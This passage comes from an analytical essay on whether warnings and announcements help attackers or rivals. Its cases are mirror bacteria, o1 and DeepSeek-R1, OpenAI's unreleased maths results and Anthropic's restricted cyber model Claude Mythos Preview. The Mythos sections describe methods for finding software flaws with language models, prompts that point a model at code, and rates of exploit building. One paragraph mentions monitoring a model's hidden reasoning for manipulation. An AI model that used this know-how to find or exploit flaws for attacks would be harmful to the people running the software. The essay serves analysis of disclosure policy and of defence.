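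Official bodies responded quickly, and *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* lists many of the responses. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the group's recommendations in September 2025. The US Congressional Research Service and UNESCO's bioethics committee wrote about the risks, and the UK's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting. Scientists held further meetings in Paris, Manchester and Tokyo, and Adamala's group set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion.

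In June 2026, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) reported in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* a consensus that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh any benefits. Both were founding members of the American biosecurity board, and they were reassured that this debate was taking place well before any dangerous experiment, whereas the H5N1 debate had begun with one. They applied three tests, asking whether the research addresses a serious threat, whether suitable experts have evaluated it, and whether its risks can be minimised. Mirror molecules largely passed, but mirror organisms failed because there may be safer ways to make the same proteins and even the highest level of containment might not be enough.

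Most of this activity is advice, and it is less clear how far research funders have changed their own rules. Epstein's history of American policy shows how a gap could remain. The 2013 rules for H5N1 allowed funding for a modified virus only if it could also have evolved naturally. Epstein considers this the most important of the seven criteria and criticises the government for leaving it out of its broader 2024 policy, which also didn't cover privately funded work. A mirror bacterium would be a very clear example of an organism that is very unlikely to evolve naturally.

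The warning could also be wrong. One participant at the UK meeting said that "we won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". Imperiale and Casadevall mention evidence that parts of the immune system can recognise some mirror molecules. They also raise the possibility, for which there is no evidence, that mirror microbes already exist somewhere unnoticed. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* notes that discussion so far has focused on the dangers. If the fears are exaggerated, the world loses one way of manufacturing proteins for a while. That seems a small loss, provided that funders aren't also scared away from mirror molecules, which is why Imperiale and Casadevall want people to be precise about whether they mean mirror molecules or mirror life.

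### Which choices favoured defenders

The DNA-screening disclosure best satisfies the third principle of Lewis and colleagues. Defenders had a fix before attackers heard there was anything to exploit, and only vetted people received the remaining details. The mirror bacteria warning probably also favoured defenders, because nobody can build the bacteria yet and it is easy to decide not to try.

This case is harder to make for the other two. Defenders and attackers wanted the same list of bird flu mutations, so any version of the papers that helped one side would help the other. Fouchier could still have done better by informing health agencies privately before the conference and describing the virus more soberly. Urbina and colleagues probably gave attackers very little, but they gave defenders little beyond a reason to worry. The paper was worth publishing if drug companies did tighten control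 of their models; otherwise, it may have been a slight net loss.

How well these warnings turned out depended partly on luck. Horvitz and Wittmann found a problem that software could fix, and Adamala's group found one that was decades away. Fouchier and Kawaoka had neither advantage, so it would be unfair to judge their decisions only by the results.

The absence of any known attack is also weak evidence that the publicity was safe. Suppose each of the four warnings had a one in ten chance of leading to an attack by now, which would be alarmingly high. The chance of seeing no attacks would still be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

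## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: whether an announcement showed rivals the way

The biologists worried about readers who might start an outbreak. AI developers also have rivals, who read their announcements for clues about what to build next. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores. DeepSeek had been using a related training method since before o1 appeared, so the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI's announcement led to R1.

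### What OpenAI revealed about o1

A language model can often solve harder problems if it first writes out the intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. OpenAI disclosed in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had improved these chains with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. OpenAI wrote that o1 had learned to correct its own mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one fails.

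Two charts were probably more useful to rivals. They plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, against the amount of computation. Across the range shown, accuracy rose smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. The computation axis was logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the computation. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when it ranked 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function.

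OpenAI didn't publish o1's training algorithm or training data. It published o1-preview's chain of thought for a few example problems, but users of the product saw only a summary written by the model. OpenAI hoped to monitor the raw reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating people, and thought this would work only if it didn't train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. It said it hid the reasoning partly because it didn't want users to see it without such training. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", but didn't list misuse by attackers as a reason. It gave no reason for withholding the training method.

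### The replications

DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024, about two months after o1. Alibaba's Qwen team released its own preview, QwQ-32B-Preview, before the end of the year. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, published a report on its model Kimi k1.5, subtitled *Scaling reinforcement learning with LLMs*. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026), a later paper on reasoning models, cites both that report and a March 2025 report on the full QwQ-32B, which also has reinforcement learning in its subtitle.

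DeepSeek explained how it trained R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers started with a language model they had already built. For each question the model wrote a group of answers, and a program scored them by fixed rules. The answer to a mathematics problem had to match the known solution, for example, and computer code had to pass its tests. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to how its reward compared with the rest of the group:

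advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from their accuracy. DeepSeek calls this method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It takes less computing power than the usual approach, which trains a second model of about the same size to estimate how good an answer will be.

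The researchers gave the model no examples of how to reason during this stage, but its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew longer as it began to recheck its work. The resulting model, R1-Zero, mixed languages and its output was hard to read. To make a more polished model, R1, the researchers first trained on several thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. They used the model this produced to generate about 600,000 correct pieces of reasoning, and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks. Then they retrained the original model on all of these and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

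The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved with one attempt at each, as DeepSeek reported. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond tests expert knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, September 2024 version | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| R1-Zero | 71.0 | 95.9 | 73.3 |
| o1, December 2024 version | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 |
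| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics but scored lower on a test of factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%) and on one of two software engineering tests (53.3% to 61.7%). DeepSeek copied the scores for o1's December version from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing that version from mainland China, so the two companies may have tested under different conditions. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an independent comparison on another benchmark, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it didn't fully catch up.

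The DeepSeek-R1 paper credits o1 with being the first to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought, and says no published approach before R1 had matched o1's general reasoning. It doesn't say that R1's training method came from OpenAI. It describes the R1 work as the first open research to show that reinforcement learning alone can produce this kind of reasoning.

One of DeepSeek's experiments suggests that OpenAI had a good competitive reason to hide o1's raw reasoning. A smaller Qwen model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems after DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, but 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate reasoning examples that R1 had helped to produce. With o1's raw chains of thought, rivals could have trained their own models the same way.

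### Whether the announcement sped up DeepSeek

The case for a causal link is that the replications came quickly, DeepSeek credited o1, and several companies arrived at similar methods within months. In the search model, an announcement can speed up replication because laboratories learn from it which of several directions works. Suppose a laboratory has five directions to try, each takes two months, and one will succeed. It would need three tries on average, or six months, but only two months if it knew from the start which one works.

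DeepSeek did explore directions that failed. Early in R1's development, it tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct. It also tried a search technique inspired by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, but this worked poorly because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game. OpenAI's announcement wouldn't have steered DeepSeek away from either method, since rewarding steps is also a kind of reinforcement learning and search is also a way to spend more computation on an answer. The announcement was therefore a much vaguer pointer than the one in the example.

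The speed is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to the same independent comparison, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, compared with four months for R1. But OpenAI had announced and released GPT-4 too, so rivals knew in both cases that the capability was possible. The difference probably has more to do with cost, because matching GPT-4 meant training a very large model from scratch, while R1-Zero needed some thousands of steps of extra training on a model DeepSeek already had.

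Very fast replication can be a sign of independent work. If it takes more than two months to get from a first decision to a working preview, DeepSeek must have started before OpenAI's announcement, and its published research makes this plausible. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1. That work still relied heavily on supervised data, meaning worked solutions to imitate, so R1-Zero was an advance on it. But DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI to suggest using reinforcement learning for mathematics.

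Other laboratories also had earlier public clues to the approach. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompting trick, which he traced to a paper of May 2022. Researchers had been publishing on rewarding steps of reasoning since 2022, and press reports in 2023 about an OpenAI project called Q* had hinted at progress in mathematics. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, introducing the interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, wrote that combining language models with AlphaGo-style learning had been "a holy grail for many leading AI labs". If so, rivals were already searching for a way to do this before OpenAI announced o1.

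The announcement could still have removed rivals' doubts. A laboratory may have thought that reinforcement learning would help a little and then stop helping, so that a large budget for it would be wasted. OpenAI's charts were evidence that the gains continued, which is the proof of feasibility described in the keypad example.

OpenAI could hardly have sold the model without giving some of that proof. It released o1-preview to ChatGPT users on the day of the announcement, so even without the charts, a rival could have watched the model take longer over a hard problem and get it right. Users couldn't see the raw reasoning, and DeepSeek's difficulty with the December version suggests that access from China was awkward, but a rival needs only a few good answers to learn that a model works.

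The announcement probably made rivals more confident and led some of them to invest sooner. It is much less likely to have given DeepSeek the idea, and nobody has shown how many months it saved.

### What evidence would settle it

The best evidence would be DeepSeek's own dated records of when its researchers first used reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought, and how much computation the company gave the project before and after the announcement on 12 September 2024. If large training runs were already under way in August, the announcement can only have sped the project up. If the researchers had shelved the approach and revived it within weeks of the announcement, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI's success changed their minds.

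Records from several companies would be better still. If they all moved staff and computing power to reasoning models in the same few weeks, the announcement would be the likely cause, since other possible causes, such as better base models and cheaper computing, would have taken effect more gradually. The acknowledgement in the R1 paper can't establish whether the announcement showed rivals the way, because researchers are expected to credit whoever was first even if they had the idea independently.

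In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of the year below 20%, though on slightly stricter criteria, so there was evidently plenty of doubt for the result to remove. OpenAI withheld the cost and most of the method. Google DeepMind announced a gold-level score on the same problems within days, which was far too soon to be a response, so at least one rival had reached that level without being prompted by OpenAI's announcement.

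### How far open models trail in 2026

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. R1's four-month lag behind o1 would be ordinary today, though it looked remarkable after the long wait for an open rival to GPT-4.

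The delay can be longer than average. In April 2026 Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index, between the closed models GPT-5 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which were released about eight and five months earlier, respectively. The scores are uncertain by several points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists later estimates that open models trail by six to seven months on cyber capabilities and by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

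None of these figures measures the effect of announcements. Open developers may catch up by reading what closed developers disclose, but also by hiring experienced people, learning from public research, training on the outputs of stronger models or getting more computing power. If announcements explained much of the catching up, rivals should catch up faster on capabilities that a developer announces months before releasing the model than on those that first appear in a product. Epoch's averages don't separate the two groups.

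### Revealing a capability through its results

OpenAI's mathematical work in 2026 is a good place to look for such an effect, because the company repeatedly published results from models that nobody outside the company could use. In May it released a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which an unreleased model had found during testing. By early September it had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That month it claimed that another unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. It then claimed that a model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but it didn't say which ones, and mathematicians complained that they couldn't check the claim.

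On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results followed one fixed procedure. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. The company also released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families.

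OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians, who had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave estimates of the computation but withheld the prompts and the model's name, International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports.

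Correct proofs are unusually good evidence of a capability because a rival can check them without trusting the company. OpenAI's proofs still need checking. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Even for those results, a mathematician has to confirm that the computer checked the right statement and that the result is new.

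If most of the results hold up, rivals have learned roughly what such a model can do and how little computation each answer needs. They also have hundreds of recently solved problems on which to test their own models. The 372 families amount to about one for every eleven problems posed, but that isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Rivals have learned much less about how to train such a model. OpenAI named the general method for o1 but hasn't done so this time.

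The company also had reasons to want attention. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that impressive mathematics could support its planned stock market launch. Information can also flow to a developer. The same article reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

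Anthropic and Google had both reported advances in AI mathematics by 8 September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), so those advances can't be responses to the October release. They could be responses to the disproof OpenAI published in May, or the three companies may have been working on the same problems at the same time. It is too early to tell whether the October manuscripts changed any rival's plans. The strongest evidence that they did would be a company with little previous interest in research mathematics suddenly putting large amounts of computing power into it.

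## Claude Mythos Preview: an announced capability and a test of what pointing adds

OpenAI's mathematical results gave rivals something to imitate but were of little use to criminals. Both groups would be interested in a model that finds flaws in software. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to release it to the public. Within days, security companies were testing whether cheaper models could find the same flaws if someone showed them where to look. These tests come unusually close to measuring how much such a pointer helps.

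### What Anthropic announced and what it held back

On 26 March Fortune reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left by mistake in a publicly searchable data store, along with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. According to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic described the model in the draft as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could cope with. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model. Attackers and rivals therefore had the general claim 12 days before the official announcement.

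Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It also wanted better safeguards against dangerous outputs before it released models of this kind widely.

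Anthropic withheld most of the flaws as well as the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a few that developers had already repaired, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. More than 99% were still unrepaired, and for some of these the team published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that it matches. This partly solves the problem Kaminsky had in 2008, when people doubted a flaw they couldn't see, but until the document comes out, a sceptic can't tell whether it describes a real flaw.

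The team did publish its search method. A model first ranked a program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. The team then gave separate copies of Mythos Preview one file each, with an instruction that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Attackers could copy this as easily as defenders could, but other security companies were already using much the same method.

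Anthropic was most worried about exploits, working attacks that take advantage of a flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's skill at building them as one of the main reasons for restricting it. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model, had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Carlini and colleagues also report that engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

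In the expression for a pointer's extra harm, a model like this raises *A*, the share of searchers who could carry out an attack. Restricting access to the model holds *A* down. Announcing the model can't give anyone the skill to attack, but it might raise *S*, the number of people searching, or help them decide what to try. Anthropic decided both to restrict the model and to announce it, and a good reason for the first decision isn't necessarily a good reason for the second.

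### Showing other models where to look

Stanislav Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he took flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave the relevant code to eight smaller or cheaper models, most of them open-weight. The flaws included the old OpenBSD flaw and one in FreeBSD, another operating system.

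Fort gave the models only the function (a short block of code that does one job) that contained the flaw and explained where some of its data came from, so they didn't have to search the rest of the code. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that AI developers charge by). The OpenBSD flaw is much subtler. Only one of the eight recovered all of it, and one other came fairly close, even though the prompt also hinted at the kind of mistake to consider.

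Soon afterwards a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model reported a flaw there too. Fort then ran several models on both versions. Six of them completed three runs on each version, reporting a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A model can find every flaw it is shown by nearly always answering yes. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the test, compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding a needle in a haystack.

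False alarms on that scale would make a search almost useless. If a program has 1,000 functions, one of them seriously flawed, and a model flags that one and two thirds of the others, someone has to go through 667 warnings to find the one that matters. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a freshly repaired function looks very much like the faulty one. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, also got the repaired code right every time, but it had only three runs, and random guessing would do as well one time in eight.

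The question itself probably contributed, because handing over a single function and asking about security flaws suggests that there is one. Fort concedes that his prompt may have coaxed the models. He also describes the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He didn't test whether any of them could build a working exploit.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave the models less help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports on five models, three of them leading commercial ones, with eight attempts at each task. The researchers first supplied the whole file containing the flaw and asked the model to find it. No attempt identified either flaw completely and correctly. The researchers then narrowed the task to the function, without AISLE's hints.

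AISLE later built a scanner that doesn't need to be told where to look. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes how a cheap model writes a short briefing on each file, uses it to look for flaws, and then reviews its own findings sceptically over several rounds. The scanner treats every file alike, so it should be able to find the FreeBSD flaw without knowing the location. However, the detection rates Fort reports come from runs on the one file he knew to be faulty. He had also tuned the prompts for common types of error in this kind of code, and the FreeBSD flaw is a common type.

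The table sets the designs side by side.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE, first test | Function, context and, for OpenBSD, a hint | 8 of 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models recovered it fully |
| Semgrep, narrow | Function | No full finding, but Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of it in every run | Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus each recovered it fully in 1 of 8 runs |
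| Semgrep, wide | File | GPT-5.4 explained part of it in 2 of 8 runs | No full finding, though Qwen 3.6-plus came close once |
| AISLE, scanner | File, with an automatic briefing and review | Found in 13 of 18 runs | No result reported |

The companies used different models and marked the answers differently, so small differences between rows mean little. Semgrep's text and tables also give inconsistent results for DeepSeek R1 on the FreeBSD function. But the broad pattern seems sound. Naming the function was nearly enough for the best public models to find the simple flaw, while naming the file usually wasn't enough unless a good scanner helped. Most models missed the subtle flaw even when they were given the right function. In one of Semgrep's runs, DeepSeek R1 listed every element of the OpenBSD flaw and then concluded that the code was safe.

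Semgrep claims that none of the models finds the flaws without "extremely revealing hints", which slightly overstates its results. Two models each got the OpenBSD flaw right once with no hint beyond the name of a function, a modest hint compared with a description of the mistake. Eight attempts are also very few. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would probably fail all eight, but would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300. Someone with a cheap model can afford 300 attempts, provided there is also a cheap way to recognise the right answer.

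The scanner's results on repaired code may therefore be its most interesting. It raised only one false alarm about the FreeBSD flaw in 18 runs on the repaired file. GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly reported a flaw in all three runs of the earlier test, but made no such mistake in three runs inside the scanner. This is good evidence for AISLE's claim that the system around a model can matter as much as the model, though AISLE's business depends on that claim. Semgrep reported that models do better when conventional software first picks out promising code, and it too has a commercial interest, because it sells such software. Both companies published their prompts or test materials, so others can check their work.

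Fort also ran the scanner on all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The scan took ten hours, and all of that weekend's scans and tests cost less than $100 in total. Hundreds of possible flaws remained after the automatic review. Fort's team looked closely at the top 30 to 40 and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them.

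Naming the right file would shrink that search 35,000-fold, but it would save very little money because reading every file is so cheap. It would save the work of sorting through hundreds of candidates. Most of the effort here goes into checking candidates rather than reading files, unlike in the keypad example, where a pupil finds out at once whether a code works. The ability to build exploits therefore helps with the search too, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

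### Pointing at a flaw and announcing an ability

AISLE's first test suggests that Anthropic had good reason to withhold which functions contained unrepaired flaws, though many people took the test as evidence that Anthropic was being needlessly secretive. If a model that anyone can download can recognise a simple flaw when given the right function, then naming that function before the flaw is repaired gives attackers most of what they need to find it.

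The general announcement contained no such pointer. Kaminsky had pointed to one system, but Anthropic announced thousands of flaws across most of the world's important software. Attackers already assume that every large operating system has undiscovered flaws, so the claim does almost nothing to narrow their search. Unlike Kaminsky, Anthropic made its announcement with hardly any patches ready, which would have been reckless if it had said where the flaws were.

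An announcement like this could still do harm by persuading people that AI is worth using for attacks. How much it could persuade them depends on what they already knew, and by April 2026 a lot was public about AI's abilities in cybersecurity. Fort writes that AISLE had been finding unknown flaws with AI since mid-2025, with more than 180 publicly catalogued by the time of the announcement. Nolan notes that in February OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in its "high capability" category for cybersecurity. Attackers were also using AI before the announcement. A group backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's own coding tool to try to infiltrate roughly 30 organisations.

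For finding flaws, the announcement was mostly an attention hazard, since the ability was already public and Anthropic only made it more prominent. For building exploits, it was closer to an idea hazard, because Opus 4.6 could hardly do this and rivals now knew that a general-purpose model could. Carlini and colleagues added that they hadn't trained the model specifically for such work and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a rival who read this would also learn that no special training was needed.

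A fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs, as the Linux changes that gave away Meltdown did. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can build exploits for flaws whose fixes many users haven't yet installed. Defenders therefore need enough of a head start for users to install the patch as well as for developers to write it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that, for this reason, the organisation normally keeps detailed reports private for several months after a fix. Mozilla released a dozen of them early because so many people were interested and it wanted other developers to start searching their own code.

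### What happened after April

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the closest rival to Mythos Preview, arrived within weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the two in May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. Both models did much better than AISI's earlier trend predicted.

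AISI dates both models' jumps in ability to April. GPT-5.5, like Google DeepMind's gold-medal mathematics result of 2025, almost certainly came too soon to be a response to a rival's announcement, or even to the leak. That weakens the case for silence, because if Anthropic had kept quiet about its model, people would still have learned much of what was possible from OpenAI's.

The simulations also lacked active defenders. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that in AISI's first tests, in April, the model performed better than its predecessors but could not reliably attack well-protected networks. The Decoder, covering the same tests, added that comparable models were probably not far behind.

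Open-weight models matter more for misuse because anyone can remove their safeguards and nobody can withdraw the models after release. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading ones trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. On the simulated network attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it rests on fewer tests.

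If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model with similar abilities would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warns against that kind of forecast because the models it compared came before the big jump in April, and open developers may take longer to repeat it. Open models are already cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

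The release dates don't fit very well with the idea that announcements shortened the lag. V4-Pro, which had a five-month lag on the short tasks, came out in about April, too early for its developers to have responded to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 came out two months later, so its developers could have changed some of their later training in response, but nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

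Firefox is the best-documented case among defenders. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423. Mozilla fixed all 271 in a single release and rated 180 of them as high severity. An attacker usually has to combine flaws to get through Firefox's several layers of protection, so a high-severity bug may not be enough on its own to attack users. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

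These repairs resulted from access to the model rather than from hearing about it. The rise had also begun earlier. In February Anthropic privately sent Mozilla bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and Mozilla then built its own search system and ran it with publicly available models. Fixes had already reached 60 to 70 a month in February and March. A private demonstration evidently convinced Mozilla without a public announcement. But there are far too many software projects for Anthropic to approach individually, and most maintainers would hear of the danger only through the news.

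Mozilla's method deliberately uses pointing. Its prompts essentially tell the model that "there is a bug in this part of the code" and ask for a test that proves it, though Mozilla doesn't know whether the bug exists. The unfounded claim makes the model look harder, and the test filters out imaginary bugs that the model would otherwise report. Models' tendency to say yes, which spoiled AISLE's first test, therefore becomes useful.

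AISLE's response is a small example of an announcement directing a search. The company chose to scan the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels after Anthropic showcased flaws in both. One of the bugs it found was in the same part of FreeBSD as the Mythos flaw, although it had scanned everything else too. AISLE reported its findings to the maintainers and then gave the scanner away, so attackers can use it as well.

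What criminals and hostile states did after April is much harder to see, and no before-and-after comparison of their behaviour seems to be public. Counting AI-assisted attacks wouldn't show whether the announcement had an effect. Attackers were already using Claude before it, and the models available to them have improved since, so the number would probably have risen anyway. Private messages like al-Zawahiri's, in which attackers discuss the announcement and change their plans, would be better evidence. So would a sudden rise in April in attempts to find flaws with older models, because those models hadn't become more capable. AI companies have the usage records to look for such a rise.

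### The charge that the warning was advertising

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program for transferring data that runs on a great many devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) he called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". He had expected a long list of flaws when someone scanned curl with Mythos Preview, but the scan found one, of low severity. The security expert Bruce Schneier also dismissed the episode as marketing. Critics had said much the same in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, citing the danger of misuse.

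Anthropic certainly had a product to sell. Once the free credits run out, partners pay five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6. Files leaked in March included plans for a retreat at an English country house where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude features. According to Nolan, the leaked draft also described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. If so, restricting it lost Anthropic fewer sales than one might think.

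The charge makes one claim about the model and another about motives. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission), examines the first. It argues that curl is a poor place to look for easy flaws because it does relatively little and every major AI tool has already checked it. Stenberg himself reports that earlier AI scanners had found a dozen or more flaws there, and accepts that those may have been the easier ones. Firefox, a much larger and more complicated program, gave the opposite result.

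Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are close on general hacking tasks, and GPT-5.5 is cheaper, so it is the better choice for most work. But on a test of building exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Mythos Preview reached the most serious level on 16 to 18 of them and GPT-5.5 on one or two. Semgrep's *Mythos* also identifies building exploits, rather than finding flaws, as the model's biggest advance. So the critics' view is reasonable for general hacking ability, but they seem to be wrong about building exploits, which Anthropic gave as a main reason for restricting the model.

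The essay also says, based on LinkedIn, that Schneier "apparently" advises AISLE, whose test was his main evidence. This means that some of the people accusing Anthropic of commercial motives had commercial ties of their own. It is no reason to reject the test, which Fort qualified more carefully than many of the people who cited it.

Results can't show what the motive was, because an accurate warning can also be good advertising. Anthropic's conduct over time is somewhat better evidence. A company that restricted a model only for publicity would have little reason to keep restricting it after the press coverage died down. Six months on, Anthropic still vets people who want its models' full cyber abilities. On 6 October it replaced the invitation-only arrangement with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. This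 is consistent with the original explanation, that defenders should get access first, but also with Anthropic having found a new product to sell to security teams.

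## Safety as the stated reason for secrecy about AI

Critics of the Mythos announcement suspected Anthropic of describing a danger in order to sell a product. A developer can also cite a danger in order to hide a product's workings from competitors. Outsiders struggle to tell this apart from honest caution because they can't see what the developer is holding back.

### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

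OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a long technical report. The report gave the model's scores on dozens of exams, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 placed around the top 10% of test takers. It left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, and how OpenAI had assembled the training data and trained the model. OpenAI's stated reasons for the omissions were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

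Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge the next day that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding details of GPT-4, though he expected that to change as models became more powerful. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build, and many other companies wanted to do the same. His answer suggests that competition alone would have been enough to keep the details secret in 2023.

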